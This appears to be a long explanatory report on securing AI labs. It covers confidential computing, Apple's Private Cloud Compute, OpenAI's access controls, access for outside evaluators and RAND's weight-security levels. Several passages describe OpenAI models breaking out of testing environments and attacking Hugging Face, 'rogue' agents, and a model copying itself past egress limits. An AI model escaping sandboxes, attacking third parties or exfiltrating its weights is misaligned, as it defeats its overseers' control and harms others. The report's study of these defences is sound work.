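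Saidi notes that the proof assumes that the hardware and the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, are correct. The older proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, extends to the compiled program, so its users do not have to trust the compiler. AWS says it plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. For the engine itself, the proof is much stronger evidence than the NCC review, because it concerns actual code and covers cases that nobody thought to test. But it does not cover the rest of Nitro, such as how AWS issues tokens to its administrators.

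### Apple's five requirements

AWS does not need to read what its customers' virtual machines are doing, but Apple runs the AI model itself, and the model needs the user's request in readable form. Ordinary end-to-end encryption keeps messages unreadable to the company that carries them, so the model could not process the request. Apple therefore tried to build servers that could read a request while its employees could not.

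Apple set five requirements. One, "stateless computation", is that a server may use personal data only to answer the request and must keep none of it afterwards, even in logs. Another, "enforceable guarantees", is that technical measures must back every promise. These promises cannot depend on equipment such as an ordinary load balancer, which might record thousands of requests while someone is troubleshooting it.

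The requirement for "no privileged runtime access" forbids any interface that would let staff bypass the privacy protections, even during a serious outage. It also forbids any way of expanding access on a running server, since removing the shell would achieve little if an engineer could install one.

"Non-targetability" means that an attacker cannot target a specific user without attempting an attack on the whole system, which Apple would be more likely to notice. Finally, "verifiable transparency" means that outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that Apple's servers run that same software. Without this last requirement, users would have to trust Apple's claim that it had met the other four.

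### One request, from the phone to deletion

Suppose an iPhone user asks about the deposit clause in a draft lease, and the phone needs Private Cloud Compute to answer. The phone's traffic passes through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. The unencrypted part of the request contains only the information Apple needs to find a suitable model and a single-use credential that shows the request is legitimate without linking it to a person.

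Apple's load balancer gives the phone a subset of the servers, or nodes, that are probably ready to take the request. Because the load balancer cannot identify the user, it cannot direct a particular person's requests to a node that an attacker controls.

The phone then checks each node. The node has a certificate that Apple issues after inspecting the hardware. It also provides an attestation, which is a statement, signed by its hardware, identifying the software it is running. The attestation contains measurements, which are fingerprints calculated from the code, so changing a program changes its measurement. The phone looks for these measurements in a public log of Apple's software releases. Apple cannot remove a release from the log without being detected. If a node's software is not in the log, the phone sends that node nothing.

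The phone encrypts the request so that only the nodes that pass can read it. Load balancers and other equipment along the way do not have the keys. On the node, a security component called the Secure Enclave protects the decryption keys and prevents anyone from copying them out. The node decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

Apple also allows for mistakes in its own software. The node periodically recycles the areas of memory that handle user data, in case any data remains there. Each time the Secure Enclave restarts, it creates new encryption keys for the node's data storage and discards the old ones, so nobody can read what the node stored earlier. An attacker who took over a node could decrypt only a small portion of incoming requests and could not choose which users they came from.

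Apple promised to publish every production release for inspection within 90 days of adding it to the log, so a release could be in use for a while before outsiders see it. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) objects that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a later expansion to Google Cloud, where software attestation for some critical components relies on at least two independent vendors.

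### What a reliability engineer can see

The engineers who keep Private Cloud Compute running have far fewer tools than their counterparts at Google. Apple left the remote shell, debugging tools, and general-purpose logging out of the nodes' software. A node can send out only structured logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance and audited. Several independent layers of review check that these do not expose user data by accident. The source code that accompanies Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* includes the program that filters the logs, so outsiders can check how it works.

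An engineer could see that some answers had become slow if Apple had decided beforehand that nodes should report response times. The engineer could not open the slow requests to find out whether they all involved long leases, and could not attach a debugger to the program that runs the model. Adding a more detailed log entry would require a new software release, because a node cannot load new code while it is running. Users' devices would refuse to send data to the updated nodes until the release was in the public log.

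Apple's design builds least privilege into the machine itself, whereas Google's proxies depend on a policy file that someone can edit. But Apple's developers must guess in advance what information an engineer will need in an emergency, a problem Google solved by keeping some access.

### How confidential computing works

AWS and Apple design much of their own hardware. Companies that use standard chips can get similar protection from confidential computing, which Intel and NVIDIA build into some of their products. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains how it works on a server with Intel processors and NVIDIA's B200 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the model's computation.

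An operator first starts a protected virtual machine. The Intel processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the server's operating system never have, and detects attempts to tamper with that memory. It also measures the software the machine loads at launch. Meanwhile, the GPU starts in its own confidential mode.

Before the machine receives any secrets, its hardware has to show what software it is running. The Intel processor signs a measurement of the virtual machine, and the GPU signs its own report. A remote party, such as a customer's computer or a server that holds encryption keys, checks that the signatures trace back to the manufacturers and that the measurement matches the software it expects. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the attestation passes these checks.

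The remote party can now send its prompts, or the key that unlocks an encrypted copy of the weights. Data travels encrypted between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs if the model is spread over several. The operator can still stop the machine, but cannot read or secretly alter what is inside.

Attestation shows which program is running but not whether the program is safe. If the approved software sends every prompt to its author, the attestation will still be valid. Someone has to inspect the software and confirm that it matches the measurement in the attestation, which is why Apple publishes its releases.

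AWS argues that Nitro's ordinary virtual machines already protect customers from the cloud operator without any change to the customers' software. However, customers have to trust AWS's hypervisor and the company's claim that its staff have no way to misuse it. Intel's design leaves the hypervisor outside the protected area, so customers do not have to trust it with their data but do have to trust Intel and NVIDIA.

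### What it costs in speed

Encryption takes time, and older estimates of the slowdown vary widely. Two sets of measurements from 2026 compare the same work with confidential mode on and off. Asad and Grunseid used a server with eight B200s. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used a machine rented from Google Cloud with a single H100, an earlier NVIDIA chip.

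| Source and chip | Work | Output lost in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, B200 | Inference on one GPU, modified software | Under 1% in most tests, up to 6.5% for some long requests |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200 | Inference on four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200 | Inference on eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200 | Inference on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
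| Asad and Grunseid, B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Wang and colleagues, H100 | Inference with a 7-billion-parameter model | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, H100 | Inference with a 30-billion-parameter model | 17.5% |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference in speed by the slower, confidential speed. The percentages in the table are relative to the normal speed, as are those of Asad and Grunseid. On the H100, users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first piece of an answer. The larger model reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 in normal mode. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity as a starting point. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports tests on another NVIDIA chip, the H200, in which the performance loss was large for short inputs and small batches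 and shrank as inputs and batches grew.

Asad and Grunseid trace much of the cost to the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU. Each command took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of 12.25. A popular inference program sends about 185 commands each time it generates the next token, or piece of text, for a batch of users. The extra time for each of these steps should therefore be:

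185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

In a test with a real model, a step took 4.51 milliseconds in normal mode and 6.79 in confidential mode, a difference of 2.28. The close match supports the explanation. It also suggests that bundling many commands into one would reduce the delay. In an artificial test, bundling every command cut the time per step from 2.41 to 1.04 times the normal figure.

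Some of the slowdown remains even with better software. GPUs that share a model have to exchange data, and encrypting that traffic slowed common types of exchange by about 10%. Training slowed more because the GPUs exchange a great deal of data during it.

The two studies used different models, software and amounts of tuning, so the difference between their results does not show that protection slows newer chips less. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in reporting a small slowdown. Neither study tested whether the protection works, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, a check on start-up software, turned off. The results still suggest that speed is no longer a strong objection to confidential inference for a company with engineers who can tune it.

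Confidential mode also makes it harder for those engineers to find out why a program is slow. NVIDIA's profiling tool normally records GPU activity for this purpose, but the tool disables GPU tracing in confidential mode because the recordings could leak protected data. Asad and Grunseid had to switch on a debugging mode to time individual commands.

### Users' data and model weights

Apple's design protects users' data from the company that runs the servers, and all five of its requirements concern that data. Protecting model weights is a different problem, because the people to keep out may work for the company that owns the model. Apple protects the model on each node against alteration, but its requirements would not stop an employee from copying the weights before they reach a node.

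Nitro can protect weights from a cloud provider's staff. AWS treats the weights that an AI developer loads into a rented machine as customer data, which AWS's operators cannot read. AWSInsider (2024) reports that AWS names this protection as a goal for AI work. But the developer's own engineers administer the virtual machine, so they can still access the weights.

AWS has a separate goal of letting customers load weights into hardware where their own users and software cannot reach them. One tool for this is Nitro Enclaves, which AWS introduced in 2020. An enclave is a closed compartment beside a customer's virtual machine, with its own memory and processor cores but no SSH or permanent storage. A company can encrypt a secret and set its key service to release the key only to an enclave that attests to running an approved program. The company's engineers can then start the program without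 having the key. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) warns that attackers can still target an enclave from the virtual machine beside it. In 2025, AWS also introduced attestation for whole virtual machines.

The same method could protect weights on GPUs in confidential mode. The approved program would load the weights and answer requests, but have no command for exporting the file. This would keep out the developer's staff only if there were no unprotected copy elsewhere, such as on a researcher's laptop, and no single person could change the list of approved programs. Anyone who could change the list alone could approve a program that copies the weights out. Changes to the list would therefore need multi-party authorization, and people would again have to decide whether to trust a colleague's request.

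This arrangement suits inference because the program changes fairly rarely, so a company can inspect each version before approving it. It suits research as poorly as Google's code review does. Each change to the measured code produces a new measurement, so a researcher would need either a new approval for every edit or a single approval for a program flexible enough to run whatever the researcher writes, including code that copies the weights.

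## The case for broad access for researchers

Approved tools and locked servers work best when a company knows in advance what its staff will need to do, but researchers often can't predict this. A researcher studying why a new training method fails will write a program, run it and revise it based on the result, and the third version may need data that nobody considered when writing the first. Defenders of broad access conclude that the people who build and study models should be free to run their own code, read their colleagues' code and look inside the models. The company would keep its strictest controls for a few assets, above all the model weights.

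### What researchers need to reach

Waiting for approvals takes up more of researchers' time than most other staff's. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), which describes the computers on which the company trains its models, calls research a unique security challenge because the work is so varied and changes so quickly. If a researcher changes a program ten times a day and each change waits half an hour for a colleague's approval, the waits add up to five hours, although the researcher may have other work to do in the meantime. A reliability engineer who needs one approval a day waits half an hour. The colleagues who review the researcher's changes lose time too.

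Faults in a model can also be harder to find than faults in a web service. A training run can finish without an error message and still produce a model that has learned the wrong thing. To find the cause, a researcher may have to read the training examples, compare the model with copies saved earlier in the run, or examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while answering. Apple's servers report only measurements specified in advance, which would be little help with a new kind of fault.

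Safety researchers need some of the most sensitive access. A test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon has to use a version without the usual refusals, because otherwise it mostly measures the refusals. Other safety work depends on reading a model's internal activity, known as its activations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system whose first stage inspects this activity at every token, which could not have been built without access to it. But a company could give researchers a tool that returns activations or retrains a model without giving them a copy of the weights. Safety research is therefore a strong argument for deep access but a weaker one for letting people copy the weights.

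The last argument is that staff who know what their colleagues are doing can notice problems. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a republished New York Times report, describes two unnamed employees who told top executives they were worried about poor monitoring of the newest models during tests. They did so months before OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Times, which saw messages containing the warning, reports that executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures as a result, while a company spokesman said it takes such concerns seriously.

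The employees could give this warning only because they knew something about how the tests worked. But they say it changed nothing, so sharing knowledge widely inside a company helps only if managers act on what staff tell them.

### OpenAI's access system in 2024

OpenAI's 2024 post shows how a laboratory can try to keep research flexible while protecting model weights. OpenAI's researchers worked in environments built on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where Kubernetes, a widely used cluster scheduler, ran their programs. An internal service called AccessManager controlled access. Each resource had its own policy, strict or loose, that determined who could approve requests to use it.

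A researcher who wanted to study an unreleased model would search OpenAI's AccessManager for the storage that held its weights. GPT-4 would then suggest a role that gave access to it. OpenAI added these suggestions to steer people away from broad roles that grant far more access than they need. People checked the suggestion in case it was wrong. Because the storage held weights, the request also needed multi-party authorization. The permission expired after a set period unless the researcher renewed it.

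OpenAI used network rules to limit the researcher's programs to sending data to a short list of outside destinations. The storage had a private connection to the research environment, which reduced its exposure to the internet. Some higher-risk tasks ran in a sandbox. OpenAI also used software to detect suspicious activity, but withheld the details.

Rules for other resources could be looser, but OpenAI still required multi-party authorization before changes to the code that configured the infrastructure took effect. The post says that exceptions are sometimes vital for research and that other controls should compensate for them. It does not say how often OpenAI made exceptions or which controls it used instead.

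Approvers had a harder decision under this system than under Google's, because they agreed to a whole period of access, while a Google engineer who approves a risky command can see the command. Preventing theft therefore relied heavily on the network rules. These restricted where data could go, but the post mentions no cap on how much could leave, so the protection depended on every permitted destination being safe. OpenAI says that a leading security consultancy tested the environment by trying to break in, but doesn't name the firm or give the results.

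Much of the 2024 design seems to remain in place. OpenAI (2025) referred readers to the 2024 description in an update on its voluntary commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, an undated statement of how the company meets Californian and European rules, also lists multi-party authorization and detailed logs for unreleased weights, along with default restrictions on outbound traffic. It adds that OpenAI limits the rate at which authorized staff can use interfaces to unreleased models. All three documents are the company's own accounts of its controls.

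### What insiders described in late 2026

A Reuters investigation that NDTV republished in November 2026 describes a much more open company. It appeared a few weeks after federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in a conference room.

Most of the investigation's reporting on internal openness comes from five people whom Reuters does not name. They say that employees began raising security concerns before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and that some left meetings with leaders believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. They also say that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could read the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and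 Slack, a workplace messaging service. Three people add that employees often modified internal tools, such as the sandboxes for testing new models, and that these changes were not always checked for security problems.

OpenAI responded on the record that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. It also said it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. One of the unnamed sources agreed that OpenAI has restricted access to sensitive work.

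Both accounts could be largely true. OpenAI may have guarded its weights well while letting most engineers read most of the code, which is roughly the compromise that defenders of broad access recommend. The accounts still differ on how much sensitive material was in the code open to most engineers, and Reuters cites no internal document that would settle this. In a separate safety update, OpenAI says that it restricts "high-value algorithmic secrets" to people who need to know them. That would fit the sources' description only if those secrets were in the separate repositories.

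Some evidence from outside the company supports the claim about the shared repository. The security firm Hacktron told Reuters that its researchers broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and reached some internal systems, including that repository. Reuters also notes that the dense, complicated code may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search through it. Sharing the repository may therefore be less tolerable now than when a thief had to read the code unaided.

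An earlier break-in shows the strengths and weaknesses of the compromise. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a New York Times report that relies on two unnamed people, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from an employee discussion forum, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, because they were separate from the forum. However, someone who learns enough about a company's methods might be able to build a similar model without stealing any weights.

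OpenAI may also have left some permissions in place for too long. In *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, former safety researcher Jasmine Wang says she could still open an executive's email nearly a year after asking the company to remove her access. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. If her account is right, the expiry rule OpenAI described for sensitive resources in 2024 did not cover the executive's email.

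### What restriction costs

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. Unlike most of the Reuters account, the remark is on the record, but it is one former employee's view of what leaders care about and does not show how much speed they would lose by improving security.

OpenAI's August 2026 statement is more direct evidence that restrictions burden research. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company tightened restrictions on the environments in which it trains and tests models, which it says took substantial engineering work and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on the latest models it intended to release. When it published the statement,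 its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, and many other jobs were paused until staff could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment jobs first, which suggests that the restrictions had held up some of the research meant to make models safer.

These delays came mainly from limiting and monitoring what AI models could do inside the research systems. Human researchers had to wait, but this doesn't show how much would be lost by giving researchers less access. Part of the delay came from adding controls late, and Google had a similar problem when it was slow to enforce its checks on software. Some of OpenAI's delay may therefore have resulted from its earlier weak controls.

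In its August statement, OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, although the proportion varies a lot between tasks. A laboratory that had a fixed amount of computing power and monitored everything it ran could do only about 83% of its previous work (1 ÷ 1.2). OpenAI does not monitor everything, so this calculation does not give its actual loss.

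Reuters also reports, citing one unnamed person, that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) still calls for sandboxed environments during research, so at least some of the restrictions outlasted the emergency.

None of these accounts measures how much slower research became overall. OpenAI reports how long a pause lasted and how much computing power monitoring uses, while DePue offers an opinion, as does Thiergart on compartmentalization. A laboratory could measure the effect by comparing how long similar experiments take before and after it introduces a control, and by counting the experiments researchers abandon. Without such figures, it is reasonable to think that tight restrictions slow research, but hard to say whether a particular rule takes up an hour of a team's week or halves its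 output.

### Outside evaluators as a test case

Companies ask outside evaluators to check what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. These evaluators need much of the same access as a company's own safety researchers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines how much access to give them. The report comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and draws on workshops and discussions with 39 experts.

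The report distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the answers. They can find some dangerous answers and some ways around the safeguards, but they can try only a limited number of prompts and may misjudge why the model behaves as it does. Grey-box access adds partial information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, and may let the evaluator fine-tune the model, which can reveal abilities that prompting does not. White-box access includes the weights, activations, training data and internal documents. Hurel and colleagues think it probably allows the most accurate risk assessment.

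Evaluators may also need records of what a model has done. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, conduct a limited inquiry. According to the Journal's article in the Hindustan Times, METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help analyse the logs, and published a report on how the agents had gone rogue. An evaluator who could only prompt the model could not have reconstructed those events.

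Every evaluator with access is another person who might make a mistake or whose account an attacker might take over. In February 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues cite the case as an example of accidental exposure and blame it on human and technical errors combined with inadequate protection.

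Their matrix grades how much each kind of access contributes to eight risks. The table below gives the grades for model theft and lists every risk rated high.

| What the evaluator can reach | Grade for model theft | Risks graded high |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Bypassing safeguards |
| Weights and activations, to read | High | Model theft; accidental exposure |
| Weights and safety controls, to change | Medium | Altering the model; bypassing safeguards; use as a weapon; access that outlasts its permission |
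| System prompts and settings | Not applicable | None |
| Training data | Not applicable | Rebuilding a similar model; accidental exposure |
| Test data and results | Not applicable | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and networks | Not applicable | Access that outlasts its permission |
| Servers and other hardware | Medium | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts its permission |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, because someone could tamper with the model's behaviour directly. They consider access to prompts and test results the least risky overall. This ranking is partly a matter of judgment, because the report gives no rule for combining its risk grades. For example, system prompts and settings have no high grades but are not listed among the least risky kinds of access.

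A high grade means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. Two high grades may therefore represent very different amounts of damage. For example, tricking a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer and copying its weights both receive high grades. The report describes its grades as indicative and open to revision. Google supported the project, although the report says its views are not necessarily the company's.

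The matrix suggests that a company should match access to the test rather than decide whether to give an evaluator full access. Someone studying activations needs to read a model's internals but not change them. For this work, Hurel and colleagues recommend confidential computing or environments from which nobody can export data, along with session logs and permissions that expire automatically. Researchers inside a company could work under the same controls on its most valuable models, which would let them study the weights closely without having a copy. The tools in such an environment might still be too limited for some experiments.

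Anthropic has given one outside evaluator more access than most external testing involves. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people or competitors, and it wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as its own staff do. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, says six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

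Anthropic is developing this as the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. METR has similar publication rights. Anthropic therefore limits what evaluators can reveal as well as what they can see, and RUSI's grades do not measure limits on what they can reveal. Reuters also reports that experts worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

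OpenAI has tried a similar arrangement, a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings that METR could share. Relations between OpenAI's staff and outsiders were already tense by then. The company had fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, after investigating a suspected leak. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. All three dispute this and deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. If so, evaluators could have full access to documents and still miss what employees would have told them. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

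Even METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture, or internal design. Anthropic says information about architecture has a high risk of leaking. But the researchers OpenAI fired had been warning about new architectures that might make models more capable and harder to understand. An evaluator who cannot see a model's design would have difficulty judging whether that warning applies to that model.

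## The case for isolating model weights against states

Defenders of broad access would let researchers work freely and keep the strictest controls for model weights. How strict those controls need to be depends on who might try to steal the weights. Requiring a second person to approve every copy will stop most criminals who have taken over one account, but a government can employ hundreds of specialists, wait for years, and bribe or threaten the approvers. Those who worry most about governments would put the weights on isolated machines and limit what even trusted staff can physically take out.

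### Why the weights attract governments

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) makes the main argument for isolating weights against states, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at leading AI companies. Training a model takes computing power, data and research, and the weights are the product of all three. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and, by RAND's estimate, can run the stolen model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

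Weights are also easier to defend than a company's other secrets. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them is harder to hide than copying a document. Few of the people who use the weights need to read the file itself, so the rest can work through an interface. By contrast, an engineer can memorize an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights. Many are ordinary hacking, but others work through people. A government can bribe an employee, threaten the employee's family, or train someone for years to apply for a sensitive job. It can also pressure the company through an investor. RAND points out that recruiters need not reveal whom they work for. They can present a request as harmless, or as help for a cause the employee believes in. An employee's loyalty to the company therefore protects it less than managers may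 expect. Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her opposition to American policy in Central America, and she spied for it inside the American intelligence community for well over a decade. Identity checks don't stop a recruited employee, and two recruited employees can approve each other's requests.

When announcing its report, RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and using an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. These figures are rounded expert judgments about a target with only the basic security of an average technology company, so they do not apply to a well-defended laboratory. The experts disagreed more about the strongest attackers than about weaker ones. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew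 of had never become public. If so, public records understate the danger by an amount outsiders cannot check.

### The five security levels

Each RAND security level is defined by the attackers it should stop and includes all the controls of the levels below it. The table lists the main additions at each level that affect people with access to weights.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | What it adds |
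|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Attacks by amateurs | Least privilege, multifactor login and an access log |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights kept on servers and off local devices; hardware security keys; a log of every sensitive action |
| SL3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer authorized people; access only through software that hinders copying; multi-party authorization; constant monitoring |
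| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with physical access; keys that nobody can recover by another route |

Insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, which isn't designed to stop them. SL3 is designed on the assumption that an attacker may already be inside, and most of the measures it adds restrict authorized staff. At SL4, RAND requires specialized hardware to enforce the most important limits, because leading states may know of flaws in software and general-purpose hardware that nobody else has found.

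RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 10% chance of getting past any one layer, two independent layers would reduce the chance to 1% and four to 0.01%. But layers are not independent if one administrator manages several of them, because a government that recruited that person could get past all the layers they manage.

The experts disagreed about how many people should have authorized access to weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces ease the tradeoff between security and access by letting researchers use a model without being able to export it.

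### A plan for the middle level

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls to counter 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A company should be able to introduce them step by step in six to twelve months. The plan is designed to protect against organized criminals and insiders, so a company that completed it would still need more protection against a determined government.

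In RAND's 2024 outline of the same level, authorized staff would work with the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult. That software would offer only simple forms of access and contain as little outside code as possible, since every extra feature might contain a flaw. Using it would require multi-party authorization and security reviews. The company would store the weights on dedicated devices and use both people and software to monitor for unusual activity. Staff would know the company was monitoring them, and outside testers would try to steal the weights from an insider's position.

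Under these rules, a researcher who wanted to fine-tune an unreleased model would submit a training job and get the test results back, while the new weights stayed where they were. This is similar to Google's use of safe proxies, but it applies to a few very valuable files instead of a company's whole production system.

In May 2024, RAND said that AI companies had not widely adopted any of its priority measures, which included reducing the number of people authorized to access model weights and hardening interfaces. RAND thought all of the measures were feasible within a year. The 2026 timetable is also a judgment about what companies could do, and does not show that any have done it.

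### A network with no outside connection

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft design for it from an industry task force that Thiergart helps lead. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, published in March 2026, concentrates on what companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

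The design is mainly for a company close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The network therefore doesn't serve the public and needs no internet connection. If the company also used the same model in a public chatbot, a thief could try to steal the copy on the chatbot's servers. RAND's SL5 likewise exempts weights in production use from complete isolation, and RAND says companies need more research before they can serve a model to customers at that level.

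A researcher would access the network from a windowless, shielded room, where the rules forbid wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Inside, they could write and run experimental code quickly, without a full review of each version, as long as the code ran in a confined environment and did not access the most sensitive weights.

Those weights would be in a "weight enclave", a smaller, isolated network within the larger one. Every program that needs direct access to them would run there, including those that train the model, answer requests or study its internals. The company would have to test and sign each program before it entered the enclave, and nobody could write code interactively inside. The standard uses this separation to address the problem that Google's code review and confidential computing both create for research. Most experiments would stay fast because only code that touches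 the weights would go through the slow process. Researchers who mainly try new ways to look inside the model would still bear the full burden of that process.

Each enclave must be in a single building, and no network may directly connect two of them. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and staff must carry anything larger on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which would have to exchange huge amounts of data. They speculate that sites might instead synchronize some kinds of training once a day by transporting drives.

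The larger network can connect several sites, such as a San Francisco office and a distant data centre. Traffic between them passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so an attacker who knows a flaw in one supplier's device still has to break the other's. The draft does not settle whether even several such devices can protect a long-distance link against a state.

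An isolated network also needs outside material, such as training data and code, and an attacker could hide something harmful in it. The standard keeps all such data in a separate holding area until software has screened it, and people review anything suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method reliably detects data that a sophisticated attacker has designed to corrupt a model.

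### Vetted staff and government help

The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels by how close they bring someone to the weights. Everyone completes a background form modelled on the one American officials fill in for a security clearance. Higher levels involve interviews with the applicant and with people who know them, limits on second jobs, and a duty to report foreign contacts and travel. Staff at the top level, called custodians, also accept restrictions on where they can work afterwards. The company screens them again every 13 months.

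Only custodians may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorized people must always be present. Two people must also approve any operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian. A foreign government would therefore usually have to recruit or deceive two people, at least one of whom the company has vetted thoroughly.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can do this vetting well enough alone. A private employer can use only the sources the law allows, which excludes much of what a government knows about foreign spies. The company might need classified contracts, an information-sharing arrangement, or a new law. Government cooperation could also give companies access to encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency and to an official programme of trusted chip suppliers. The draft lets a company's own chief security officer certify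 that a building meets the standard, but leaves open whether this provides real assurance compared with government inspection.

### How long a theft would take

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. It uses the large size of the weights against the thief. If *S* is the size of the file in bytes and *r* is the speed of the connection in bits per second, the time needed to copy it out is:

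*t* = 8*S* ÷ *r*

One terabyte is eight trillion bits. Transferring it out at 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 1 megabit a second, it takes eight million seconds, or about 93 days.

The limit applies to everyone, including a custodian, a hacker using the custodian's password and a model trying to copy itself, because they all have to use the same slow link. The limit has to be in the hardware, because an administrator who could change it in software could also remove it. Thiergart and colleagues treat it as the hard cap that still holds if every attempt to detect the theft fails.

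How well a bandwidth limit protects the weights depends on its value, and the draft does not set one. The 93 days needed to steal the weights at 1 megabit a second is not long for a government, since RAND says that most advanced attackers remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them. Reducing the limit to 100 kilobits a second would extend the theft to about two and a half years, by which time the model might be out of date. But a thief who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, would need only 23 days at 1 megabit a second.

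The limit also slows legitimate work. If a word takes up about six bytes, 1 megabit a second carries roughly 20,000 words a second, enough for 2,000 people who each receive ten words a second. That might suit a company's own researchers. A public service with a million simultaneous users would need about 480 megabits a second, and at that speed a thief could steal a terabyte in under five hours. Splitting the service among many enclaves with small limits would not help much if the thief could collect different parts of the file from each.

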